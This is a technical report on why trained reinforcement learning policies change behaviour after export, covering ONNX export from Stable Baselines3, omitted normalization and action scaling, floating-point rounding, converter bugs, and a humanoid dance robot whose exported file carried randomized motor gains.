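# Why reinforcement learning policies behave differently after deployment: export, hardware and runtime gaps

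## What a policy is and what changes when it leaves the training program

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, the results receive a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The product is a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training mostly produces its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs.

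Developers often train a policy in one program and run it in another. They train it in a simulator, usually in Python on a graphics processor (GPU), and then export it, which means writing it to a file that another program, the runtime, can run. The runtime may be on a robot. It may also be on one of the platforms that Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which are servers, phones, web pages and video games. The policy's behaviour can change even if every weight stays the same, because the weights are only one part of the calculation that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

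### A balancing robot

Upkie, an open-source robot that balances on two wheels, is a convenient example because one version of its control task involves only five numbers. The policy takes four of them as input, called the observation: the pitch of the body (its lean from vertical, in radians), the position of the wheels along the ground, and the rate of change of each. It outputs the fifth, called the action, which is the ground velocity in metres per second at which the robot should roll.

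A policy for this task can be a simple weighted sum instead of a neural network. The introductory example in Upkie's documentation multiplies the four observed numbers by 10, 1, 0 and 0.1 and adds the products. Suppose the robot leans forward by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, while standing still 0.1 metres behind its starting point. The action is then 10 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 metres per second, and the wheels roll forward, in the direction of the lean. A trained network does the same job with thousands of weights instead of four.

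The example repeats this calculation 200 times a second. Each action moves the robot, which changes the observation the policy receives five milliseconds later. Engineers call this a closed loop. It lets a policy correct for a push or a bump, but it also lets an error in one action affect later ones. If a balancing robot rolls too slowly at one step, it will be leaning further at the next, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect how an image classifier labels the next.

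Training also needs a reward. In Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a similar simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the reward is +1 for every time step with the pole less than 0.2 radians from vertical. An episode ends when the pole tips further than that or, by default, after 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, so the maximum return here is 1,000. A rollout is one run of the policy, with the sequence of observations and actions it produces.

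### From sensor reading to motor command

A walking robot needs a longer chain of calculations. NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim*, a tutorial for its robot simulator, shows the code for the chain used with the H1, a humanoid made by Unitree.

Simulation code can read the body's velocity directly from the physics engine. A real robot has no such readout, so the policies in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depend on a state estimator, a program that works out the missing quantities from the onboard sensors. Even a simple quantity can have two slightly different definitions. For example, the pitch velocity that Upkie supplies is a reading from the motion sensor in the body, which is not exactly the rate of change of the pitch angle.

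The code around the network then assembles the observation. For the H1, this is a list of 69 numbers in a fixed order. The first twelve are the body's linear velocity, its angular velocity, the direction of gravity and the operator's command, three numbers each. The rest are 19 joint positions measured from a default pose, 19 joint velocities and the network's previous 19 outputs. Because the observation includes these outputs, an error in them returns to the network at the next decision even if the body has not yet moved.

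Many training programs normalize observations before they reach the network, subtracting from each input a mean recorded during training and dividing by a recorded spread. If a joint's velocity had a mean of 0 and a spread of 2 radians per second in training, a reading of 3 enters the network as 1.5. A runtime that omits normalization passes the network 3 instead. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the mean and spread stop updating after 100 million samples, and the developers store them with the policy.

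The network turns the 69 inputs into 19 outputs, one per joint. Policies are commonly designed to use these outputs differently during training and after deployment. During training, the policies in *Agentic Robot Creation* draw each action at random from a bell curve centred on the network's output, so that the robot tries different actions. After deployment, they use the output itself as the action.

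An output is not yet a motor command. For the H1, surrounding code multiplies it by 0.5 and adds the joint's default angle. The default for the knee is 0.79 radians, so an output of 0.2 becomes a target of 0.89. A low-level controller then converts the target into torque using two numbers per joint, the PD gains:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × joint velocity

With the knee at rest at 0.84 radians and a stiffness of 200, the torque is 200 × 0.05 = 10 newton-metres. The same network output would produce 5 newton-metres with a stiffness of 100.

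| Step | In the H1 example | Where it usually lives |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation | Body velocity and the direction of gravity | Robot software; in training the simulator supplies the values |
| Building the observation | 69 numbers in a fixed order | Surrounding code |
| Normalization, if training used it | Subtract the recorded mean, divide by the recorded spread | Sometimes the network file, sometimes a separate one |
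| Network | 69 numbers in, 19 out | Network file |
| Scaling and offset | 0.5 × output + default angle | Surrounding code, with values from a settings file |
| PD control | Distance from the target angle becomes torque | Motor controller or simulator, with gains from a settings file |

Only one row belongs to the network file in every case. In *Exploy*, a library for exporting policies, Bellicoso and Wollschläger observe that most files in ONNX, a common format for neural networks, contain the network's structure and weights but not the code that builds observations and processes actions. An exception is Stable Baselines3's *Exporting models*, which places the division of pixel values by 255 inside policies that take images. More often, the rest is kept separately and someone has to remember it. The instructions for Upkie's *PPO balancer*, a trained balancing policy, tell users to save the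 policy's configuration along with its weights. The deployment artifact is the exported file together with everything the receiving program reads from it, including settings.

### What can change at deployment

The surrounding code is the most likely part to change, because somebody usually rewrites it, in C++ for a robot or in JavaScript for a browser. The order of the inputs is easy to get wrong. For example, Upkie has a second interface, with steering, whose observation lists position first and pitch second. If the four-number controller from above received position and pitch in that order, it would compute 10 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.05 = −0.95 metres per second, and the robot, which is leaning forward, would drive backward and tip further. The program would show no error, because it received the right number of inputs. The colour channels of an image can be misordered in the same way. *XPolicyLab*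 (2026), a standard for evaluating robot policies, fixes their order in one place so that a policy can't be trained with one order and tested with another unnoticed.

Settings can change while the code stays the same. NVIDIA's debugging advice includes several examples of robots with the right policy and a wrong setting. An H1 with the wrong default ankle angle walks on tiptoe, and one with too little stiffness and damping in its arms swings them too far. A Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, moves too little when its stiffness and damping are both too high.

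Then there is physics. A different simulator calculates contact and friction by different methods, so the same torque produces a somewhat different movement.

Timing matters because a policy is trained to act at a fixed rate. The H1's physics advances in steps of 0.005 seconds, and a setting called decimation determines how many steps pass between decisions. At a decimation of 4, the network would run 50 times a second. NVIDIA's tutorial also shows a Spot whose simulation runs at 60 steps a second, although its controller needs 500. On real hardware, reading sensors and computing an action also add delay. In Upkie's 200-hertz loop, a delay of 20 milliseconds means that each command responds to a lean from four steps earlier.

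The remaining changes are in the network's arithmetic. The exported file determines which numbers to multiply and add, but the order of the additions depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation such as a matrix product. Kernels differ between processors and library versions. The number format may also change through quantization, which stores or computes the network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network fits on a small device. Haj Yahmed and colleagues consider quantization harder in reinforcement learning than elsewhere in deep learning because the policy runs in a closed loop, where the current action strongly affects the states and actions that follow.

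### Software gaps and the sim-to-real gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the real environment, mainly in dynamics (what state follows from an action) and perception (what the sensors report in a given state). For example, simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real limbs bend, and they rarely model the drop in battery voltage that weakens the motors under load. The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in the real world. A policy that tolerates the differences between the two environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap.

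The survey's broad list of causes includes mismatched control rates and missing filters, which are software faults that would exist even if the simulator described the world perfectly. This report uses a narrower definition of a sim-to-real gap: the difference that remains when the deployed software repeats the training program's calculations exactly but the world responds differently. If the policy's behaviour still differs when the deployed software runs in the original simulated world, the
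 gap is a software or numerical one. Running the software there is also a practical test, since it puts no robot at risk. A second physics engine does change the world that the policy acts in, but this report counts it as a software gap because both worlds are programs and anyone can compare them directly.

An inaccurate simulation and a deployment mistake can produce the same symptoms but need different fixes. If a robot's knee stops short of its target, the motor may be weaker than the simulated one, or someone may have entered the wrong stiffness. The usual remedy for an inaccurate simulation is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass during training until the policy can handle a range of them. This might also hide the stiffness error, but correcting the number would be simpler and would not require retraining the policy.

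### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The usual format for neural networks, float32, has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Around 100,000,000 the gap is 8, so float32 cannot represent 100,000,001 and the processor rounds it to 100,000,000.

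Addition then ceases to obey the rule, familiar from school, that grouping makes no difference:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. The processor rounded correctly both times.

Sums inside a network are seldom so extreme, but there are a great many of them. Each unit in a layer multiplies all its inputs by weights and adds the products, so a unit that follows a layer of 512 adds 512 numbers. A processor with many cores may split such a sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and combine the subtotals, while another processor splits it differently. A single rounding in float32 shifts a result by at most about six parts in 100 million, but the shifts depend on the order of addition, so the final digits differ. Thinking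 Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this in a more precise format with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

A calculation normally gives the same result every time on the same GPU and software library version, so numerical differences between setups are not random noise. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got the same bits every time. Changing the GPU or the library version may change the result, but the new result will normally be just as repeatable.

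### Three standards of sameness

Whether a deployed policy is "the same" as the trained one depends on how they are compared. The strictest standard is bitwise identity, which requires the two programs to produce outputs equal in every binary digit when given the same observation. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of the difference between lists of numbers: the share of entries that differ and the average relative size of the differences. Both are zero only when the lists are bitwise identical, so changing even the last digit of one entry makes them positive.

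A looser standard accepts outputs within a tolerance that someone has to choose. Shanmugavelu and colleagues mention a quantum-mechanics program with some tests that allow deviations of only 10⁻¹⁴. A walking robot doesn't need such a tight tolerance. If the H1's network output for the knee is off by 0.00001, the target angle changes by half that and the torque by 0.001 newton-metres, while the joint's limit is 300. But this applies to a single decision, and small errors can grow over time in a closed loop.

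The third standard is equal return, which compares the outcomes of whole episodes. It does not imply the first, because a return is a sum of rewards and discards most of the detail behind them. In Gymnasium's pendulum task, a controller that holds the pole nearly motionless and one that lets it swing between −0.15 and 0.15 radians both collect 1,000, though they may hardly ever apply the same force. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a task can have many optimal policies, all with the same value, so this is not limited to easy tasks with a capped score. The difference is harmless to someone who only wants the pole to stay up, but it matters more to someone who has to replace worn motors or wants to reproduce a particular fall to find its cause.

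Agreement within a tolerance also does not guarantee equal return. The pendulum stops earning reward when the pole's tilt reaches 0.2 radians. If the pole reaches 0.1999 radians in one program and 0.2001 in the other, the first earns a full return and the second loses the reward for the rest of the episode.

Even when two robots' network outputs match bit for bit, the robots can behave differently. Two humanoids can run the same network on the same stored observations and produce identical outputs while one has half the correct stiffness in its knees. The stiffness is applied after the network's output, so a comparison of outputs misses the error, which shows only when the robot tries to stand.

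## Exporting a Stable-Baselines3 policy to ONNX

Stable Baselines3 is an open-source Python library of reinforcement learning algorithms. It builds its policies in PyTorch, a neural network framework, and has no export tool. To run a policy elsewhere, developers can copy and adapt a few dozen lines of code from the library's documentation. This code produces a working ONNX file, but the file leaves out several steps that turned observations into actions during training.

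The example task is Gymnasium's Pendulum-v1. Unlike the cart-and-pole task described earlier, it has a motor at the pivot, which has to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The policy observes three numbers (the cosine and sine of the rod's angle, and its angular velocity) and chooses a torque between −2 and 2.

### Where the exported file begins and ends

The developer loads the trained model and puts its policy inside a small wrapper class that only calls the policy. The developer then passes the wrapper to PyTorch's exporter with a dummy input, an array of random numbers in the shape of an observation. The exporter records the operations the policy performs and writes them to the ONNX file with the weights. For a policy trained with the PPO algorithm, the exported model returns the action, an estimate of future reward and the logarithm of the action's probability. For the SAC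 algorithm, the developer exports only the part of the model that chooses actions.

Python users normally get actions by calling `predict`. Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies* shows that this function rearranges images before they reach the network and rescales or clips the action afterwards. A wrapper around the training environment normalizes observations before `predict` receives them. The exported file contains none of this code, so the runtime has to perform these steps.

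Other libraries have the same division. In the forum thread *Compute_single_action(obs, state) of policy and algo*, an RLlib user loaded one checkpoint both as a complete algorithm and as a bare policy. The weights and observations matched and random exploration was off, but the actions and average rewards differed considerably. The user suspected that the two objects compute actions differently.

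### Actions on the wrong scale

SAC squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. `predict` then stretches it to the range that the task accepts:

command = low + 0.5 × (output + 1) × (high − low)

With a torque range of −2 to 2, an output of 0.5 should be rescaled to −2 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.0, but the exported file returns 0.5. A runtime that sends this value directly to the motor applies half the intended torque at every step, and no error appears because 0.5 is also a valid torque. The mistake is worse when the range is not centred on zero. For a throttle that runs from 0 to 10, an output of 0 should be rescaled to 5, which is half open, but without rescaling it closes the throttle.

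PPO needs a different correction because, by default, its output is already in the task's own units. `predict` only clips it to the limits, so 0.5 stays 0.5 and 3.1 becomes 2. Applying SAC's formula to this policy would double every torque. The export guide includes a warning that post-processing is missing, described as "clip or unscale the action to the correct space". Whether to clip or unscale depends on the training algorithm and, for PPO, on an optional setting that makes it squeeze its output as SAC does.

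### Observations in the wrong form

The normalization wrapper, called VecNormalize, keeps a running mean and variance for every input. The code from Stable Baselines3 computes

normalized value = (observation − mean) / √(variance + 0.00000001)

and limits the result to between −10 and 10. Take an input with a training mean of 5 and a spread of 2, which the wrapper stores as a variance of 4. An observation of 8 should reach the network as 3 / 2 = 1.5. If the runtime skips normalization, the network receives 8 and still returns an action. PPO's default network is built from tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, so the policy may also respond only weakly when the observation changes. Partial fixes go wrong just as quietly. A programmer who divides by the stored variance and forgets the square root passes 0.75, and one who forgets the limit turns an observation of 30 into 12.5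 when the policy never received more than 10 in training.

These statistics go into a separate file. The example code in Stable Baselines3's documentation includes the reminder "Don't forget to save the VecNormalize statistics when saving the agent". The code also turns off further updates when it loads the statistics. If updates stay on, each new observation shifts the mean and variance, so the same sensor reading produces a slightly different input later in the run. The file is in Python's pickle format, which is awkward to read from C++ or JavaScript.

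Published policies follow the same pattern. Hugging Face's *ppo_lstm-CarRacing-v0*, a downloadable racing policy, comes with a separate file named vec_normalize.pkl. This policy is also recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. `predict` takes the old memory as an argument and returns the new one. A runtime has to pass the memory along in the same way and clear it at the start of each episode.

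Missing normalization statistics can also hurt the performance of agents trained with CleanRL, another library. In madlsj's discussion thread *Why is there no design evaluation and save model module?*, one user asked why a reloaded agent performed worse than it had in training. After the user retrained the agent and loaded the saved observation statistics with it, its returns were similar to those from the end of training. The user concluded that the normalization wrapper "is really part of the policy/agent", although the code does not present it that way. Another participant had the same symptom and removed the wrapper because the task's own code already normalized the observations, but the agent still performed badly in evaluation. That participant's evaluation code stored each new observation under a misspelled name, which Python treated as a new variable without raising an error, so the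 policy kept acting on the first observation of the episode.

The exported file already divides image pixel values by 255, but an earlier version of Stable Baselines3's guide instructed users to preprocess observations themselves. A developer who combines the old advice with the current recipe divides twice. A fairly bright pixel of 200 becomes 0.78 and then 0.003, so the network receives an almost black image.

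The other easy mistake is to pass the colour channels in the wrong order. Image libraries usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values together, whereas the network takes all the red values first, then all the green, then all the blue. If a programmer passes the image unchanged, the runtime will usually report a wrong shape. Reshaping the array removes the error but scrambles the picture, because it changes the array's declared dimensions and leaves every number where it was. For an image of two by two pixels, the "red" channel would then contain the red, green and blue values of the first pixel and the red value of the second.

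### Random or fixed actions

The recipe calls the policy with `deterministic=True`, so an exported PPO policy returns the mean of the Gaussian from which training sampled its actions. The exporter records only the operations that ran, so this choice is fixed in the file. In Python, `predict` samples actions at random unless the caller sets `deterministic=True`. A developer who measures the return with the default settings is therefore evaluating different behaviour from that of the exported policy. Exporting with `deterministic=False` would send exploration noise to the motors. It would also produce a different action each time for the same observation, so the outputs could not be compared directly with those in Python.

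### Longer routes to a browser or a small chip

The most direct way to run the policy in a web page is to keep the ONNX file and run it with ONNX Runtime Web, a browser version of ONNX Runtime. The guide links to a complete example, a car-dodging game, whose developer exports the normalization statistics as JSON so that the JavaScript program can apply them. The guide's own, shorter example includes neither normalization nor post-processing.

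Exporting a policy to TensorFlow.js, a JavaScript library for neural networks, requires converting it from PyTorch to ONNX, then to TensorFlow, then to TensorFlow.js. The last converter has no maintainer. The guide therefore lists exact versions of eight packages and calls for an older version of ONNX's list of operations. If the last step fails, the guide recommends upgrading TensorFlow and trying again.

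Google's Coral is a low-power chip that can be plugged into a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer. To run on it, a policy is converted from PyTorch to ONNX, then to TensorFlow, and finally to TensorFlow Lite. The policy also needs quantization, which loses some accuracy and creates another way to misread an output. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) points out that a network quantized with LiteRT, the current name of TensorFlow Lite, can return integer codes, which the calling program has to convert back with a stored scale and offset. With a scale of 1/128 and no offset, an output of 0.5 is returned as 64. A program that treated 64 as a torque and clipped it to the legal range would apply the full torque of 2.

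None of these conversions restores a step that was missing from the first file. Some incompatibilities do produce an error, however. In *How to use model ONNX trained with Rllib in Unity Editor*, a forum user describes importing a policy trained with RLlib into the game engine Unity, which reported that expected entries such as "version_number" and "continuous_actions" were missing from the file.

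### Why one dummy observation is a weak test

The PPO recipe ends with a check that runs the exported model on a single all-zero observation and prints its output next to PyTorch's, for the developer to compare by eye.

An all-zero observation is a poor test input. The first layer's weights multiply the inputs, so they have no effect on the result when every input is zero, and swapping two inputs changes nothing. The test is weaker still if the developer runs the example exactly as printed, because the code saves a newly created PPO model as a stand-in for a trained one. In such a model, the biases (the constants each layer adds) all start at zero. The tanh of zero is also zero, so the action and the value estimate are zero whatever the weights are, and an export that scrambled every weight matrix would pass. An all-zero observation also cannot occur in Pendulum-v1, because the sine and cosine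 of an angle are never both zero.

Testing with a varied set of observations would reveal damaged weights. It would also have revealed a mistake in a GitHub discussion that Lightrun reproduces, where a user posted an export recipe for a SAC policy with several kinds of input. The recipe's wrapper created a new feature extractor, the first part of the network, with random weights instead of using the trained one. The exported file had the right structure, and a maintainer found the problem by reading the code.

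Even with better observations, comparing the file with `model.policy` does not reveal a missing step, because both begin and end at the same points. If the correct SAC torque is 1.0, both return 0.5 and the test passes. A useful test covers every step from the raw sensor reading to the final command in both the training and deployed programs. The developer can record a few hundred observations from a rollout in the training program, before normalization, together with the commands that reached the simulator. The deployed program should then produce the same commands from those observations, within a tolerance.

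The guide comes closer to this in its section on SBX, a sister library that uses JAX instead of PyTorch. The example there draws a random observation, compares the ONNX file's output with that of `predict`, and stops with an error if they differ. But it tests only one observation and uses an untrained policy, whose small outputs are unlikely to need clipping.

### What developers asked about

Haj Yahmed and colleagues studied the problems that practitioners posted on Stack Overflow about deploying deep reinforcement learning. They searched posts up to October 2022 by tag and keyword, removed irrelevant ones by hand, and kept 357. Of these, 152 concerned servers and cloud services, 91 game engines, 69 mobile and embedded systems, and 45 browsers. They sorted the posts into 31 challenges in 11 categories.

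Among the deployment questions, 74% had no accepted answer, compared with 68% in a sample of 339 other questions about deep reinforcement learning. When there was an accepted answer, the median wait for it was 22.6 hours for deployment questions and 8.8 hours for the others. The difference in waits is more striking than the difference in acceptance, because chance alone would produce a gap of six percentage points or more about 8% of the time with samples of this size, and some people never mark a good answer as accepted. Among game-engine questions, 66% had no accepted answer, slightly better than the sample of other questions, and the median wait for browser questions was 3.1 hours.

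Agent export made up 13% of the mobile and embedded questions, or about nine posts. Four of these were about converting a model between formats, and two were about quantization. Input data of the wrong size or shape, a related problem, was much more common, accounting for 9.3% of posts across all platforms.

To validate the categories, the researchers emailed a survey to 218 people and received 21 responses, from 13 researchers and 8 practitioners. Sixteen of the 21 had encountered problems with data processing. Only four had encountered problems with agent export, and two of them rated those problems as highly severe. The survey is therefore evidence that agent export problems occur, but weak evidence of how serious they are.

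Forum posts are also a poor guide to silent faults, because these faults produce no error message to paste into a question, as a shape error does. A user whose robot applies half the intended torque may blame the training, and then ask about that or not ask at all. The posts cannot be used to estimate how often export fails either, because there is no count of successful deployments.

### Faults in the converters themselves

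The conversion software can also translate a network wrongly. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues analysed 200 closed bug reports in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), half about the PyTorch-to-ONNX converter and half about the TensorFlow-to-ONNX converter. Of these reports, 56% concerned crashes and 33% concerned wrong models, meaning valid files that compute something different from the original. They traced 74% of the failures to the stage that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

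The researchers also converted models to estimate how often this happens. About 1% of real models from a public collection gave outputs that differed from the original's by more than 10⁻⁷, as did 9% of artificial networks that a testing tool had assembled from random operations. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the 10⁻⁷ threshold is close to float32 rounding error and far below the testing tool's default of 10⁻³. Of the 320 mismatched artificial networks, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correctly converted one. This suggests that simple policies are at lower risk, since Stable Baselines3's default PPO network has just two layers of 64 tanh units, and converters handle those operations routinely.

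Optimizers add some risk after conversion. These programs rewrite a network to make it run faster, for example by merging two operations into one. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran the ONNX Optimizer on 130 public models and compared the outputs before and after. The optimizer crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 models, and the outputs differed for 34. By applying the 47 kinds of rewriting one at a time, the researchers found 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown.

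Runtimes and compilers have faults of the same kind. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports that two weeks of automated testing found 56 new bugs, 16 of them in ONNX Runtime, the program that the Stable Baselines3 recipe uses to run the exported file. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) reports a fault that closely resembles the reshaped image. ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX files, had to rearrange two channels holding a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h. The correct order was a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiler returned the same values in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h.

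Some conversion faults can be repaired automatically. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers before and after conversion between four frameworks and corrected the converted version, for instance by copying in the original's parameters. This resolved 462 of 755 faults.

More recent results suggest that plain conversion is now dependable for common networks. Rane converted five public models, four for images and one for text, with several current toolchains and compared their decisions on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict float32 arithmetic changed any decisions. However, small errors can go unnoticed in a classifier because its decision changes only when another label's score overtakes the top one. The largest difference in scores was 0.0045. In a policy that outputs torque, a difference of that size would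 reach the motor, although it would be slight on a scale of −2 to 2.

Rane also examined which inputs best expose a bad conversion. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 inputs on which each original model came closest to a tie between its top two labels. These exposed all 46 conversions, most of them quantized, that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, while 200 random inputs exposed 42. One quantized image model showed a larger difference, changing its decision on 51 of the 200 close calls but on only 10 of the 200 random inputs. For a policy that chooses between a few separate actions, such as steering left or right, the equivalent test set would be observations at which two actions are almost equally likely. A policy that outputs a torque has no such ties, so recorded rollouts are the more natural source of test observations.

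## A dancing humanoid whose exported file carried wrong settings

Settings kept in a separate file are easy to leave behind, so some developers store them in the ONNX file with the policy's weights. The stored settings can still be wrong. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that trembled and fell because its file contained the wrong settings, even though the network was correct.

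The robot was a G1, a Unitree humanoid that weighs about 35 kilograms and has 29 motorized joints. It had to perform Awa Odori, a festival dance from Tokushima in Japan. The dancer's raised arms lift the centre of mass, some steps put all the weight on one leg, and the 43-second routine gives small errors time to grow into a fall.

### From a video to a robot

The dance came from an ordinary instructional video filmed with one camera. One program estimated the dancer's pose in each of 1,032 frames, and another transferred the poses to the G1's skeleton. The second program kept the joints within their limits but did not account for balance. It produced a table of joint angles over time, called the reference motion.

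Shehata then trained a policy to follow the reference motion without falling, using a framework from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025). Training ran in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning software, with 2,048 simulated robots at once. The policy takes 160 inputs and produces 29 outputs, 50 times a second. It learns only this dance, so every change to the choreography requires more training and another export. The project went through eleven versions on a single consumer graphics card.

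Each export writes an ONNX file with 11 metadata entries, which are labelled values stored beside the network. They include the stiffness and damping of every joint, the default pose and the length of the motion. On the robot, a runtime called RoboJuDo reads and applies these entries.

The runtime also holds a walking policy, which uses much stiffer joints. The highest leg stiffness is 300 for walking and about 99 for dancing, so the runtime rewrites the motor gains whenever it switches policies. It reads the dance gains from the ONNX file and sends them directly to the motors, including any that are wrong.

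### The same output with different gains

In the PD formula introduced earlier, stiffness times the distance to the target angle works like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target. Damping times the joint's velocity is subtracted from this and resists motion. Liao and colleagues choose both gains by a rule:

stiffness = I × ω²

damping = 2 × ζ × I × ω

Here, I is the motor's effective inertia at the joint, ω is 2π × 10 radians per second, and the damping ratio ζ is 2. For the stiffest leg joints in the dance, which have a stiffness of 99.1 newton-metres per radian, the rule gives a damping of about 6.3.

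Suppose the network's output puts the target 0.1 radians ahead of the joint. The table shows the torque in newton-metres with the correct gains and with two sets of gains that are each off by 20%.

| Gains | Torque with the joint at rest | Torque with the joint moving toward the target at 1 radian per second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Stiffness 20% low, damping 20% high | 7.9 | 0.4 |
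| Stiffness 20% high, damping 20% low | 11.9 | 6.8 |

At rest, the torque is off by 20%, the same as the stiffness. In motion, the spring and damping terms partly cancel, so the same errors can cut the torque by 90% or almost double it.

With soft joints, the policy depends more on these torques than on reaching its target angles. Liao and colleagues describe these angles as intermediate values for producing torque, and they don't limit them to angles the joint can reach. They keep the gains low because stiff joints amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts poorly.

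No single set of gains is correct for every policy. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, found that reinforcement learning could succeed across the whole range of gains they tried, provided they retuned other training settings for each. But a policy learns how the robot moves with the gains used in training. *ECO*, a 2026 project on humanoid walking, reports having to tune the gains carefully until the real joints followed their targets as the simulated ones did, because otherwise the policy could behave differently on the robot.

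Two other incidents with the G1 show how gains affect behavior on the real robot. While Shehata was developing a way to start the dance from Unitree's own walking controller, the robot slowly collapsed when holding its standing pose with the walking policy's ankle stiffness, 80 in one direction and 20 in the other. The final design uses at least 150 in both directions. With version 5 of the dance policy, the robot completed the routine three times in a row but fell at the end, when the runtime switched to the walking policy's gains and default pose while the robot was still moving. For version 6, Shehata added an ending that brings the robot to a standstill before the switch.

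### Excellent in simulation, unstable on the floor

The faulty files produced no error at any stage. A newly exported policy that danced well in simulation made the real robot tremble, veer off course and fall, even though the file contained the correct network. Each time Shehata exported the policy again, the robot was unstable in a different way.

Failures that change with each export suggest that something random enters the file during export. A badly trained network has the same weights in every export, so it should fail in much the same way each time.

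Shehata traced the problem to domain randomization. At the start of the later training runs, the software multiplied the simulated robots' stiffness and damping by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. It also shifted the default joint angles by up to 0.02 radians and varied the masses, friction and centre of mass.

The exported file can contain wrong settings if the export code reads them from the running simulation. Suppose the correct stiffness of a knee is 99.1, but the simulated robot that the code reads has its stiffness multiplied by a random factor of 0.83. The code then writes 82.3 into the file as the design value. After a restart, the factor might be 1.14, and the file would contain 113.0. Randomized friction and mass can't cause this error, because the runtime doesn't set the friction of a real floor or the mass of a real leg. The gains and the default pose can be exported wrongly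 because training randomizes them and the file stores them.

This account fits the symptoms, but Shehata withholds the exact conditions that trigger the fault and doesn't list the corrupted values, so it is unclear which entries were wrong and by how much. If the leaked gains were within 20% of the correct ones, they were within the range used in training and should not have been enough to topple the robot. Perhaps the real robot's other imperfections had already pushed the policy close to the limit of what it could handle, or perhaps other entries were wrong too. Running the same weights with the corrupted settings and then with the repaired ones would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such trial.

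Ordinary checks miss the fault. The file passes a format check because a stiffness of 82.3 is a valid number in the right place. Comparing the network's outputs before and after export doesn't help either, because the network is correct. Results in the training simulator can also be good, because it applies its own gains and never reads the file. Shehata also replayed exported policies in MuJoCo, another simulator, with the runtime code that runs on the robot. That test could reveal wrong gains if the simulated motors use the values in the file, but Shehata doesn't say whether any of the corrupted files went through it.

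### Prevention, detection and repair

Shehata outlines four remedies. A change to the export code prevents the corruption. An automatic check detects corrupted files using only the file, without a simulator or a robot, and a second check catches files that contain no settings at all. A repair procedure restores the correct settings in seconds and keeps the trained weights, so the policy doesn't need retraining. From version 3 onward, Shehata used only checked or repaired files and reports no further instability of this kind.

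The paper gives no code for these steps, but it generally advises not letting the export code read randomized values. One way is to read the gains from the design files before the simulation starts. Another is to export without a simulator. NVIDIA's *G1 Whole-Body Tracker*, a guide to a similar policy for the same robot, does this with an export program that needs only PyTorch and one other package. With no simulation running, the program can't copy values from a randomized robot, although a saved settings file could still be wrong.

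Errors can also be easy to detect when the gains follow a rule. In the G1's dance policy, the arms and legs use only five different stiffness values, because many joints share the same type of motor. If the left knee's stiffness in a file differs from the right knee's, the file probably contains an error. Comparing the file with the five design values would also catch an error that scaled both knees' stiffness equally. These checks are needed even when a tool records the settings automatically, because the tool will copy any wrong values too.

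Shehata believes nobody had reported this kind of failure before. Any team that randomizes gains during training and saves its settings from the running simulation could have the same problem, and both practices are common.

### Training with a position estimate that drifts

The study also covers errors in the robot's estimate of its position. The policy's inputs include the difference between the torso's position and its position in the reference motion. The real robot's state estimator calculates position from the robot's movements, a method called odometry, in which small errors add up. If the estimate has drifted 10 centimetres to the left, the policy moves the robot to the right to correct an error that doesn't exist.

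Developers usually prepare a policy for bad sensors by adding fresh random noise to its inputs at every step. This noise imitates drift poorly because the errors largely cancel over a training episode. With noise of up to 15 centimetres in either direction and 500 steps per episode, the average error is typically about 4 millimetres. For version 3, Shehata added an offset to the position estimate that stayed constant throughout each episode, also up to 15 centimetres in either direction, so the policy could no longer do well by relying on that estimate. He added similar offsets to the estimates of orientation and velocity.

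The change looked harmful in simulation. The mean return, which Shehata calls reward, fell from 40.3 for version 2 to 35.4 for version 3. The corresponding values in the training logs are 40.04 and 34.87. The torso's average distance from its reference position rose from 0.13 to 0.53 metres.

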